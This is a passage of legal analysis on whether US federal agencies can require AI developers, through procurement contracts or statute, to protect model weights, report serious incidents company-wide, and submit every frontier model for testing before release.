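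Under *Kahn*, the government would have a better case. It could argue that criminals and spies use stolen models to attack federal systems, so preventing theft saves the government money. That argument is no more remote than the claim that price standards would slow inflation and so lower the government's future costs.

An agency with a sensitive use could probably put this requirement in its own contract without a new law, especially if it recorded why it needed the protection. A rule for all civilian agencies would be much safer legally with a statute, and in the Sixth and Eleventh Circuits it would probably need one. FedRAMP would probably also need an amendment to its statute. The program could argue that a developer's general security is evidence about its cloud service, but that would be a very broad reading of a law about cloud products.

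### Reporting serious incidents anywhere in the company

The government's best argument here is the 2023 attack on Microsoft, because the company did not know that its consumer login system could affect agencies. A supplier that reports only the incidents it considers relevant to agencies will sometimes misjudge which ones are, and reporting an incident is far less burdensome than rebuilding a security system.

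Developers could respond by citing *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979), a Supreme Court case about contractors' employment records. According to *Georgia*, the Court found that the procurement laws were not concerned with disclosing trade secrets or confidential business information, so they did not authorise the government's disclosure rules. However, *Chrysler* involved public disclosure, which is more intrusive than a confidential report to a customer. Developers could add that Congress passed a separate law in 2022 on incident reports from critical infrastructure companies, which suggests that it legislates expressly when it wants reports on matters outside a company's federal work.

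The First Amendment would probably not be a serious obstacle. A report that someone stole a file is a statement of fact to a customer, whereas the groups in the 2013 case had to adopt the government's opinion as their own.

The word "anywhere" creates most of the legal risk, because it would cover an accident with a consumer product that no agency uses. An agency could probably include the requirement without a new statute if it covered only incidents that could affect the service and any theft of the service's model weights. A government-wide rule covering every serious incident would probably require new legislation.

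### Testing every frontier model before any release

This requirement would reach furthest beyond the purchase. A developer that wanted to sell one model to one agency would have to submit all its future models, including those the government never bought, before releasing them to private customers.

The best argument for letting contracts govern conduct beyond the purchase again comes from *Kahn*. Carter's standards governed prices that companies charged private customers, and the court treated them as terms that a company was free to refuse. If testing prevented a dangerous model from helping people attack computers across the economy, agencies would spend less repairing their own. The government could also argue that it has an interest in models that do not exist yet, because it is buying a service to which the developer will keep adding new models.

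The argument against is stronger. The Eleventh Circuit would find that an agency has no need to test a product it is not buying, and the Fifth Circuit would probably find a major question that Congress had not clearly answered. Even *Mayes* gives only limited support, because the vaccine order covered people who worked on federal contracts or alongside those who did. A government that controls when a company may sell to everyone else looks much more like a regulator than a customer. President Trump's June 2026 order would not strengthen the government's case, because its section on testing disclaims any licensing requirement.

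A general requirement of this kind would therefore need a new statute. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Authority to Impose Requirements on Federal Contractors* notes that Congress can widen or narrow the President's power over contractors, or legislate on individual requirements. For example, Congress barred defence agencies from demanding information about contractors' political spending for fiscal year 2012.

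A statute would solve the problem of authority, but the requirement might still be unconstitutional, since Congress wrote the condition that the Supreme Court struck down in 2013. A developer of open models could argue that publishing its weights is speech, and that the government was using contracts to delay publication outside the funded work. Courts have not settled whether model weights count as speech. The government would reply that it was testing what a model can do, regardless of the ideas the developer wanted to express.

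An agency could get part of the same result without a new law by requiring tests only for models it will use, which would be an ordinary condition on the product. A developer that wanted agencies to get new models at the same time as the public would have to submit them before release. It could instead release them to everyone else first and let the agency wait.
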